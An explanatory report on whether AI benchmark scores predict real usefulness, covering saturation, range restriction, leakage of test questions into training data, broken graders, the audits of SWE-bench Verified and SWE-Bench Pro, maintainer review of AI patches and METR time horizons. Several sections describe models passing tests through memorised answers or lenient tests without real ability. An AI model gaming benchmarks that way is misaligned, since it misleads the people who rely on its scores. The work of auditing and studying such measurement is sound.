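Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark *saturated* when its top models are statistically tied near the highest score that seems achievable. If they are tied well below that score, the benchmark has only *stagnated*, and its scores may separate better models again. In practice, the two are hard to tell apart. The paper's index compares the gap between the first and fifth models' scores with the uncertainty in that gap. By this measure, 29 of 60 language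 benchmarks were highly saturated.

That count is uncertain because it depends on how the calculation treats test size. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions to stop huge test sets from dominating the results, which treats a 500-question test as if it had 22. When they used the full number instead, only 18 per cent of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, although the order from least to most saturated hardly changed (rank correlation 0.92).

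Some ceilings come from the scoring and not from the tasks. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests with open-ended scores. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) found that these scores split the benchmark's top ten models into three *tiers*, groups of models that the data can't tell apart. When they rescored the same runs as pass or fail, with the median human contestant's score as the pass mark, all ten models fell into one tier, because nearly half of all runs beat the mark and beating it by a lot earned no extra credit.

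A pass mark can only distinguish models whose ability is near it. Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's score separated the newer models into two tiers, but 89 per cent of the older models then scored zero on every contest.

Dong and colleagues also reran part of Terminal-Bench, the command-line benchmark, and recorded the quantities that its tests normally discard. Three models tied on passes. On one task, all three passed every time, but one typically made the program 10.9 times as fast, while the other two typically made it only 1.3 times as fast. That difference matters to a buyer who cares about speed, but correcting for range restriction cannot recover it from identical scores.

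### Unequal scatter and selective deployment

The correction also assumes that the scatter around the line is the same at every score. *Inverse propensity weighting for evaluating employee assessments* gives a hiring scenario in which this assumption fails. Test scores are unrelated to performance among weak candidates, who make up most of the applicants but few of the people hired. As a result, the correlation is 0.78 among employees and only 0.49 among all candidates. The correction would raise the employees' figure, moving it further from the figure for all candidates.

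AI models could easily produce the same pattern. Very weak models guess on multiple-choice questions and fail nearly all real tasks, so differences between their scores mean little. Scatter could also be larger among the strongest models if developers specialise and models with similar scores become good at different work. In that case the frontier correlation would be even lower than 0.47.

The third assumption, as Le and Schmidt (2006) note, is that selection depends only on the test. Companies choose models partly on benchmark scores, but also on price, speed, existing contracts and their own trials, and they drop models that work badly. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) describes the same difficulty with people, since researchers usually have performance data only for those who were selected and then stayed long enough to be assessed.

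Trials distort the correlation most, because they measure what the benchmark is supposed to predict. Suppose a benchmark correlates at 0.50 with the quality of models' work, and companies run trials that measure this quality perfectly. They add the two results with equal weight and deploy the top tenth of models. A model with a mediocre benchmark score is then deployed only if it did very well in its trial, while a model with a high score can be deployed after a weaker trial. Among the deployed models, the correlation is about −0.33. The usual correction would change this to −0.49, although the correlation among all the models is +0.50.

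Real selection is more complicated than this, but the example shows why data from deployed models can be badly misleading. Another correction deals with selection on a factor the researcher didn't observe. *Revisiting Case IV* points out that this correction assumes the unobserved factor has no link with performance beyond what the test already captures, which nobody can check. Selection based on a company's private trial would clearly violate that assumption.

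Selection affects benchmark data too. Zhu's main results cover only the 96 of the 548 configurations on the leaderboard page that have complete scores, and Zhu makes no claims about the others.

### Few models, many relatives

Even if all the assumptions held, the estimates would be imprecise because the samples are small. With ten frontier models and an observed correlation of 0.47, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.23 to 0.85. Correcting to the full range of models raises the estimate to 0.80 but widens the interval, which then runs from −0.50 to 0.97. Brown, Oswald and Converse point out that a corrected correlation is generally less biased but has a larger standard error. Perlitz and colleagues found that the rank correlation between two chat benchmarks could range from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on the number of models they chose. They recommend using at least ten models,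 drawn at random from the whole range.

Models are also related to one another. A developer may release one model in three sizes and at several reasoning settings, and other companies may train their own models on its output. Thirty rows in a table are then far fewer than thirty independent cases. If $n$ models come in families of $k$, and members of a family correlate at $\rho_x$ on the benchmark and $\rho_y$ on real work, the effective number is roughly

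$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\,\rho_x\rho_y}$$

If 30 models come from six families of five, and the within-family correlation is 0.9 for both the benchmark score and the outcome, the sample is equivalent to about seven independent models. The 95% interval around a correlation of 0.80 then widens from 0.62–0.90 to 0.12–0.97. Keeping one row per model helps when the same model appears at several reasoning settings, but models in the same family still resemble each other.

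Models from different companies can also resemble one another. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a cluster of eight frontier models whose deviations across 62 questions correlated at 0.90 on average. Adjusting for question difficulty lowered the average to 0.84. If models share weaknesses that a benchmark misses, adding more of them to the sample won't reveal those weaknesses.

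### Should anyone correct the figure?

The spread of scores is the main point of dispute for job applicants, but it is easy to compute for AI models because hundreds of benchmark scores are public.

The case for correcting the correlation is that studies with different samples are otherwise hard to compare. One team might find a correlation of 0.47 among ten leading models and another 0.80 among a hundred, and a reader could wrongly conclude that they disagree about the benchmark. A company could similarly misjudge a benchmark that it used to cut fifty models to five. The scores may hardly predict which of the five is best, but they may have been much more useful for ruling out the other forty-five.

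The argument against correcting the correlation for a narrow range of models is that a buyer choosing among the last five has no use for a correlation across fifty. The correction also assumes a linear relationship, equal scatter around the line and a simple selection process, and AI models plausibly violate all three assumptions. The uncorrected correlation among similar models is a better guide to that final choice, provided that the sample isn't tiny or distorted by earlier trials. A buyer who is still drawing up a shortlist needs the correlation across a wide range of models, ideally measured directly on such a range.

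Forecasters of progress also need the wide range, but their forecasts depend on the distances between models as well as their order. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated how fast the price of a given level of AI capability was falling. Although removing six benchmarks that might have leaked into training data left the ranking of models almost unchanged (rank correlation 0.998), it lowered the estimated annual fall in log price by 0.40 to 0.51 under two of the three statistical treatments. The main estimate was only 0.51.

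A regulator has to consider models that no buyer would shortlist, such as cheap open models that someone has modified, and models that a developer has finished but not released. Data on deployed models leave out both groups. If the regulator wants to set a threshold above the scores of all current models, correcting for range restriction means assuming that the relationship between scores and outcomes stays linear above those scores, which nobody can yet check.

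The fitted line would often be more useful to all three than a correlation. An invented example is "Ten more points on the benchmark go with six more tasks completed out of a hundred, give or take eight." If the assumptions hold, such a result applies equally to a wide group of models and a narrow one.

### How much do close ranks mean?

The best evidence on closely ranked models comes from SWE-bench Verified, whose maintainers publish every agent's result on every task. The benchmark consists of 500 real issues from software projects, and an agent solves an issue if its change to the code passes the project's tests. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 submissions from 2023 to 2025, so the newest models are missing. The top two agents each solved 396 issues. The top ten all solved the same 285 and all failed the same 51, so only the other 164 issues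 distinguish between any of them.

Reliability, measured by how consistently the issues separate the agents, was 0.994 across all submissions, 0.722 in the top twenty and 0.475 in the top ten. This drop is another effect of range restriction, this time within the benchmark itself. If errors are random, as is usually assumed, a score with a reliability of 0.475 can't have a correlation above √0.475, or about 0.69, with any other measure, however closely the tasks resemble real work.

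To compare two agents, Liu and colleagues looked at the issues that only one of them solved. If one agent alone solved $b$ issues and the other alone solved $c$, the difference is larger than chance would usually produce when

$$|b - c| \gtrsim 1.96\sqrt{b + c}$$

Neighbouring agents in the top thirty typically differed on 61 issues, so one had to lead by about 15 issues to pass the test, and the typical lead was one. None of the 29 neighbouring pairs passed, and separating the typical pair near the top would take about 26,000 issues of the same kind. But SWE-bench can rank agents well when they differ enough. On a larger set of 2,294 issues, where scores ran from 0.2 to 52.6 per cent, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs passed.

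Dong and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different test. The top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers in September 2024, but two years later the top ten spanned 3.6 points and formed a single tier. Stricter checks of the agents' code rejected 17.7 per cent of the median agent's passes, and the corrected scores reversed the order of 8 of the 18 pairs of agents next to each other in the ranking. Deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many pairs, so the original order within these pairs was mostly noise.

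In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) weighted the benchmark's 12 software projects equally and required a lead of at least two points to count a winner. Of the 45 pairs in the top ten, 5 had a stable winner, 39 were too uncertain to call, and 1 had a result that depended on the weighting. When Huang tested all 45 pairs jointly, none had a clear winner.

These tests probably understate the uncertainty. Liu and colleagues had one run per submission, and Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated runs often vary more than simple sampling theory predicts, especially for agents.

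The leading agents on a leaderboard aren't always the hardest to separate. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (2026) could rank 69 per cent of 1,225 pairs of agents. It left only 18 per cent of pairs in the top ten unresolved, compared with 52 per cent in ranks 20 to 30. However, it allowed a 20 per cent error rate for each pair, which is lenient.

A near-tie on one benchmark also doesn't mean that the models are equally good, so a buyer who treats them as interchangeable could make an expensive mistake. Four models within 0.9 points of one another on the coding benchmark DeepSWE were up to 34.8 points apart on *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), where each task combines two kinds of work in code that the agent has never seen. The two benchmarks differ in scoring and software as well as tasks, so it's unclear what caused the wider gap.

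Some leaderboards have started to show the uncertainty in their rankings. *CoArena* (2026) gives a range such as "1 to 3" instead of a single rank, and doesn't rate an agent with fewer than 30 comparisons. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) separates two reasons why such a range can be wide. One is uncertainty about a model's average performance, which shrinks with more data. The other is that the model's rank differs between tasks, for example first on some and fifth on others. More data won't remove that difference, so a buyer with one kind of work needs the results for that work.

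## Do scores hold up on new test questions?

To predict useful work, a benchmark's scores must at least hold up on new questions of the same kind. They may not, because most benchmarks are public and developers have strong reasons to do well on them.

### How a score can rise without the ability

The most obvious reason for scores to drop on new questions is *test-set leakage*, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. This can happen without dishonesty, because developers train on text from much of the public web, where people post benchmark questions, often with solutions. A model that has memorised an answer can get the question right without being able to work it out.

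Developers may also train a model on tasks that resemble the benchmark. This is harder to judge, because practice on similar problems can teach a real skill. The score is misleading when the model learns habits that help only on that benchmark, such as matching its answer format or the quirks of its grader.

Human tests have the same problems. People tend to do better when they retake an aptitude test, especially if the questions are the same, and many candidates pay for coaching. Coaching can make a test fairer if it gives everyone the same familiarity with the format, but it distorts the results when only some candidates get it and their scores rise more than their ability. Leakage can be much more extensive with AI models, since some can write out most of a test set, while a person may remember a few questions from last time.

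A developer can also raise a published score without changing the model. Scores depend on the test harness, so a developer could try several harnesses and publish only the best score. It could also leave out benchmarks on which the model does badly, which would make the model look better even if every published score were correct.

Repeated attempts at the same test have a similar effect. Suppose an agent passes each of 11 tasks half the time. Its average score is 50 per cent, but the best of five attempts averages 67 per cent, and the best of ten averages 73 per cent. On new tasks, its score would average 50 per cent again.

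Faulty questions and graders can make scores too low or too high. A test may be so strict that it rejects correct work or so lenient that it passes half-finished work. If nobody can answer a question from the information given, most models that pass it have seen the answer, so a faulty question can raise the scores of models to which answers have leaked.

### The AssetOpsBench competition

AssetOpsBench tests AI agents on the upkeep of industrial equipment, such as working out which faults a chiller's sensors can detect. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition built on it. All teams had to use the same model, Llama 3 70B. They could change how the agent drew up its plan on the planning track and how it carried out the plan on the execution track. Only 11 of the 149 registered teams received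 a combined rank for both tracks.

Teams could submit up to 50 times and saw their scores on 11 public-phase tasks, but they never saw the questions. The organisers then ran each team's best submission on 11 hidden tasks.

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Mean public score | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Mean hidden score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Rank correlation, public with hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |
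| 95% interval | 0.36 to 0.87 | −0.64 to 0.45 |

A stable average score does not mean that the ranking of systems is stable. The average execution score hardly changed on the new questions, but the new ranking seems unrelated to the old one. Planning scores fell by 11 points, yet the ranking partly held.

The intervals come from Fisher's approximation, which converts a correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

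$$\operatorname{artanh}(-0.13) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{13-3}} = -0.131 \pm 0.620$$

Converting back gives a range of −0.64 to 0.45 for the correlation. That includes a fairly useful positive correlation, so Patel and colleagues go too far in concluding that public execution scores do not help predict hidden performance. With 11 pass-or-fail tasks, chance alone gives a score near 55 per cent a standard deviation of about 15 points. The public leader's execution score fell from 72.7 to 45.5, a difference of only three tasks, from eight passed to five. Since every team used the same model, the competition provides little evidence of how well such tasks would rank different models.

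The drop on planning is about as large as expected from keeping the best of several attempts, although the hidden tasks may also have been harder. Four teams tied for the top public planning score of 72.7. The organisers' starter code reached this score almost unchanged, and other entries with prompts up to 12 times as long did no better.

The retrospective reports the planning correlation as 0.69 in its main text and 0.62 in an appendix. A second paper by Patel and colleagues repeats the 0.69. The appendix gives a p-value of 0.04 for the lower figure, which is correct for 11 teams, but with 20 teams it would be about 0.004. The lower figure therefore probably covers only the 11 teams in the final ranking, which would give it a confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.89.

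The grading also had an error. The organisers meant 10 per cent of the score to come from a measure of how closely an answer's meaning matched the reference. They left this measure on a scale from 0 to 1 but added it to scores on a scale from 0 to 100, so it contributed at most 0.05 points. Correcting the scale would have swapped the top two teams.

### Where the order survives

The best-known evidence that rankings can hold up on new questions is the 2019 ImageNet replication, in which accuracy fell but the ranking stayed the same. (Patel and colleagues wrongly cite it in their second paper as showing that ranks fall.) But Koyejo points out in *Compass and certificate* that the replication tested only one kind of change, a fresh and harder set of photographs. It doesn't cover leakage, or cases where some model families have trained for the test more than others.

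*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of how an agent behaves in a team, such as whether it resists a colleague who wants to skip a safety check. The benchmark has 160 public tasks and 80 held-out ones. Across 25 entries from 19 models, the rankings on the two sets had a Kendall's tau of 0.87. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so the rankings agreed on about 93 per cent of pairs. By comparison, the planning correlation of 0.69 in the AssetOpsBench competition corresponds to about 75 per cent of pairs, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

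The agreement is high partly because the same researchers built both sets in the same way and developers had little time to train on the public tasks. The models also differed widely, which made them easier to rank. Open-weight models averaged 31 points below the frontier ones. The result shows that 160 tasks are enough to rank such a mixed group, but a repeat comparison will be more informative once developers have had a year or two to train on the public set.

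*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) studies leakage directly. It borrows an idea from human testing, where a question is suspect if it is easier for one group than for another of equal ability. Xiao and Cheng compared how 47 public models answered 3,691 questions in the original wording and in paraphrase. A model that has memorised a question should do better on the original wording. The models' rankings on the two versions correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places.

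Such a result could also mean that the method can't detect leakage. To rule this out, Xiao and Cheng applied it to small models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. These models scored about 19 points higher on the original wording than on paraphrases, on average. When Xiao and Cheng placed some of them in the GSM8K ranking and switched to paraphrases, one fell 10 places and another 17. So the method detects at least crude leakage, but it misses models that trained on paraphrases and leakage that helps every model equally.

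The 47 models date from the era of Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, and they range from weak to strong. Such a wide range makes any ranking more stable, so the correlation of 0.997 doesn't show that leakage has no effect on the order of today's top five models.

### Unequal leakage in newer models

Evidence from late 2026 is more worrying. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four *base models*, which have not yet had the training that turns a model into an assistant. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model wrote it out word for word, with its options and the correct answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80 per cent of GSM8K and 96 per cent of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, down to a spelling mistake in the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base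 reproduced 9 per cent of HumanEval and less than 1 per cent of GSM8K.

The researchers then averaged scores over 20 benchmarks and recalculated them with every leaked question marked wrong:

| Base model | Original average | Leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

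Marking every leaked question wrong moves ERNIE from first to last, but this is too harsh, since the model might have solved many of them anyway. On GSM8K, the published figures imply that ERNIE answered about 92 per cent of the leaked questions correctly and 86 per cent of the rest. That 6-point gap is only a rough estimate of how much the leak helped, because the strict matching rule probably missed some leaked questions.

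If the same share of the removed points came from memory for every model, ERNIE would lose first place once that share reached about 35 per cent, and would come last at about 48 per cent. Leakage this unequal could easily have changed the ranking, but the study doesn't show that it did.

The researchers also found signs of leakage in finished agents. On 9 of 63 Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned rules that appear only in the hidden tests, while its predecessor did so on 1. One task asked for a four-part harmony without giving any vocal ranges. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden test checks. A model judge counted these cases, so the totals are approximate, but the vocal ranges are hard to explain unless the model had been exposed to the test.

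Finally, they repeated a comparison between 89 coding tasks and slightly altered versions of them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8 per cent on the original tasks and 62.5 on the altered ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro stayed ahead, though its score also fell, from 83.8 to 68.0. Training to the test would produce such drops, but so would alterations that made the tasks harder. Xiao and Cheng had this problem with HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, where paraphrasing lowered the scores of even their clean comparison models by about 21 points.

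### OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 software issues and keeping 500 that seemed sound. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports OpenAI's second review of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent).

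In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. One task is to change a diagram tool, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the description, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify.

The 59.4 per cent applies only to tasks that a strong model found hard, not to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4 per cent of the 500, and the true share may be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the rest. Even this minimum is well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5 to 10 per cent, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed". A model that solved every other task and none of these 82 would score 83.6 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per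 cent, which left little room for real progress.

Scores could also rise because test material had leaked into a model's training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One task's hidden tests required a parameter that its description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software release that had introduced that parameter. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had gained in the previous six months.

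OpenAI also had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for 15 turns per task to see what they had memorised. All three reproduced the original fix or exact wording from some tasks. OpenAI didn't estimate how much this raised each model's score. The audit is strong evidence that leakage was widespread, but it gives no reason to think that leakage favoured one of the three companies.

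OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of leakage. Within eight months, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. AI agents supervised by a researcher had judged 200 of the tasks broken (27.4 per cent), and human engineers had judged 249 (34.1 per cent).

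The top model's score of 80.3 per cent means it passed about 587 tasks. Only 531 tasks were sound by the first count and 482 by the engineers' count, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the first count, or 105 by the engineers'. Some of these had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix would pass. On others, the model may have inferred the missing detail from the surrounding code or reproduced it from its training data.

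Faulty tests don't necessarily change how a benchmark ranks agents. In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) found that 25 of the 98 graded milestones in SWE-Milestone, another coding benchmark, had a test that depended on a name or path nobody could infer from the description. Units of code with such a dependency failed in 80.6 per cent of runs, compared with 48.4 per cent for similar units without one. Removing the affected tests left the ranking largely unchanged, presumably because they affected most agents about equally.

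*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail with the results of leakage checks, the unstated requirements in its tests, and a second score on any cleaner subset of questions. The second score is the most useful part for a buyer, who could then see whether the models rank differently on that subset.

### When leakage changes the order

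Write a model's published score as $a + g$, where $a$ is the score it would get on new questions and $g$ is its gain from leakage. A worse model overtakes a better one when its extra gain is larger than the better model's real lead. If gains are unrelated to $a$, the correlation between published scores and scores on new questions is

$$\frac{\sigma_a}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_g^2}}$$

where $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_g$ are the standard deviations of $a$ and $g$ across models. The average gain doesn't appear in the formula. If leakage adds 15 points to every model, the level is badly wrong and the order is untouched.

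Suppose instead that gains vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation is then 0.97 across a wide range of models whose real scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, but only 0.51 among leading models whose real scores have a standard deviation of 3 points. Leakage that barely changes the overall ranking can therefore reorder the leading models. This fits Xiao and Cheng's stable ranking of 47 varied models, as well as the possible reversal among four base models that originally scored within 8 points of one another.

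Leakage is therefore most likely to inflate scores without changing the ranking when developers draw on the same public data and the models differ widely in ability. It can change the ranking when one developer has trained on the test and its rivals haven't, or when the models are close in ability. Leakage can also raise a weaker model's score far more than a stronger one's, because a model that already answers 95 per cent of the questions correctly can gain at most 5 points.

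### What a hidden test set can show

Keeping the questions secret prevents most leakage, but outsiders then can't check them for faults. OpenAI's engineers could find hundreds of broken tasks only because they could read them. Secrecy also becomes less effective with repeated use, because developers learn a little about the hidden questions each time they get a score back and adjust the model.

A hidden set also shares most of its features with the public set. In the AssetOpsBench competition, eight of the 11 hidden tasks involved the same machines as the public phase. One public task was to summarize a chiller's events in June 2020, and its hidden counterpart was to summarize those from the first week of that month. The format and grading method stayed the same. An agent that does well on both sets has shown that it can handle new wording.

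Patel and colleagues acknowledge in their second paper that they have no data on outcomes that would show how useful an agent is at work, such as how many false alarms it raises and how often operators override it.

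## Do coding scores predict useful software work?

For coding, there is some evidence about real outcomes. Many coding benchmarks use tasks from public software projects, so researchers can ask the people who run those projects whether they would accept a model's answer.

### How SWE-bench Verified works

Each of the benchmark's 500 tasks starts with an *issue*, usually a bug report, that someone filed with one of 12 open-source Python projects. A programmer later fixed the problem, and the project's *maintainers*, who decide what goes into the code, accepted the fix. A model receives the issue's text and the code as it was just before the fix, and has to write a *patch*, or set of edits, that solves the problem. It doesn't see the human fix or the tests that will grade its patch.

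A program then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The first group, which failed before the human fix and passed after it, checks whether the patch solves the problem. The second group, which passed both before and after the fix, checks whether the patch has broken anything. A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test in both groups.

The tasks are real, but Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that most are small. Engineers who reviewed the benchmark estimated that 39 per cent would take an experienced programmer less than 15 minutes and another 52 per cent between 15 minutes and an hour. These estimates may be optimistic, since other engineers took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four of the "15-minute" tasks. About 87 per cent of the tasks are bug fixes, and nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django.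 The builders kept only issues whose fix came with new or changed tests, and then removed unclear ones, which favours isolated bugs with good descriptions. The benchmark covers little of the work programmers do when they design new features or start from vague requests.

Even for bug fixes, the tests check only whether the code behaves correctly, so a patch can pass all of them and still be too clumsy for any maintainer to want it.

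### Would maintainers accept the patches?

In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a study of this question. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest). They reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 of the 500 issues and decided whether they would merge each one into the project's code. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. By METR's counts, 265 of the patches had passed the automated tests. METR included the 31 that had failed to check whether good patches sometimes fail the tests. This seldom happened, as maintainers would have accepted a failed patch for only one of 27 issues.

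The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches without being told which patches were human. The projects had accepted all 47, but the maintainers would now merge only 68 per cent of them. Much of the disagreement seems to be over finishing touches, because the maintainers rated the average human patch as 90 per cent of the way to being acceptable.

METR treated the 68 per cent as the best score that anyone could expect from these reviewers, and divided each model's result by it:

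$$\text{adjusted merge rate} = \frac{\text{share of the model's patches that maintainers would merge}}{0.68}$$

A model with 34 per cent of its patches merged gets an adjusted rate of 50 per cent. The automated score needs no adjustment because human patches always pass the tests. METR counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected.

After adjustment for maintainers' strictness towards human work, the merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58 per cent of issues, while maintainers would have merged its patch on about 23 per cent, or 34 per cent after adjustment. Maintainers would therefore reject roughly six in ten of the patches that passed, or about four in ten after adjustment.

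The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. METR's margins of error also leave out the uncertainty in the baseline, which comes from only 47 human patches. The true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 81 per cent, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points, still large at the low end.

Maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: some didn't solve the problem despite passing the tests, some broke other code, and some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4 passed more tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but most of the gain was in patches that maintainers rejected for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as the two newest Claude models (61 patches, against 60 and 63) but wrote substantially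 worse code by the maintainers' standards.

METR also asked whether real usefulness is improving more slowly than the scores. In the main analysis, the gap grew by 9.6 points a year, but this result is not robust. The table shows how both findings vary across analyses, with standard errors in brackets (a 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate).

| Analysis | Average gap, in points | Growth of the gap, in points per year |
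|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| No adjustment for the human baseline | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Only models that led the field at release | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |

The average gap is large in every row, but its growth ranges from clearly positive to negative. METR calls it only weak evidence of slower progress.

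METR cautions that its study doesn't establish that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each agent had one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after review. Better instructions might also fix many of the style problems. The newest model tested dates from September 2025, and later ones may do better. The reviews were somewhat artificial, since the issues were old and the maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks. METR disputes the naive reading that a score of 60 per cent means a model can resolve 60 per cent of real issues, and the study is strong evidence against it. METR doesn't claim that benchmarks carry no signal or that people should stop using them to compare models. The 24-point gap in the study can't be assumed to apply to a model released in late 2026.

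### How METR estimates time horizons

A percentage score also gives no idea of how big the solved tasks were. METR's other well-known measure, the time horizon, expresses difficulty as the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete its tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time $t$. One way to write such a curve is

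$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is 50 per cent. If $h$ is 8 hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model should succeed on 80 per cent of 2-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 32-hour tasks. Its *80 per cent horizon* is then 2 hours.

The horizon measures tasks by how long they would take a person, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. A 2-hour horizon means an agent succeeds about half the time across 2-hour tasks, not that it has a 50% chance on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a failed task will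 therefore often not help.

Horizons became hard to measure as models improved, because the curve can't be placed accurately unless models fail enough tasks. METR (2026) said in January that its suite had relatively few tasks left that the newest models couldn't do. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, added that people had often guessed how long the longest tasks take humans instead of measuring it. METR later warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite.

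The human times are a weak point more generally. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. That makes sense, since an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't affect how fast they grow. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler had no data to test this.

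METR then added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in November. In METR's original chart, the length of the tasks that leading models could complete had doubled every four months. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), growth was still exponential on tasks whose answers a program can check.

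Models did worse on tasks where success is hard to score. They designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models have improved at designing evaluations, however. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

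### Are the tasks too tidy?

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how widely people share METR's chart of rising time horizons, often to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. That conclusion depends on METR's tasks resembling ordinary work, which critics doubt. The original tasks are self-contained, come with precise instructions and have answers that a program can check.

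The best numbers on the size of the problem come from AI companies that studied their own staff's work. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how well agents do tasks that its researchers actually give them. Agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks of two to four hours, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They completed 79 per cent of the checks on training runs but only 25 per cent of the complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model.

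Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons measured in real work with those expected from the same models' benchmark scores. At 80 per cent success, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's real-work horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also compares OpenAI's figure with a benchmark-based estimate of 26.7 hours for the leading models. That estimate is 133 times as long, which implies that OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes.

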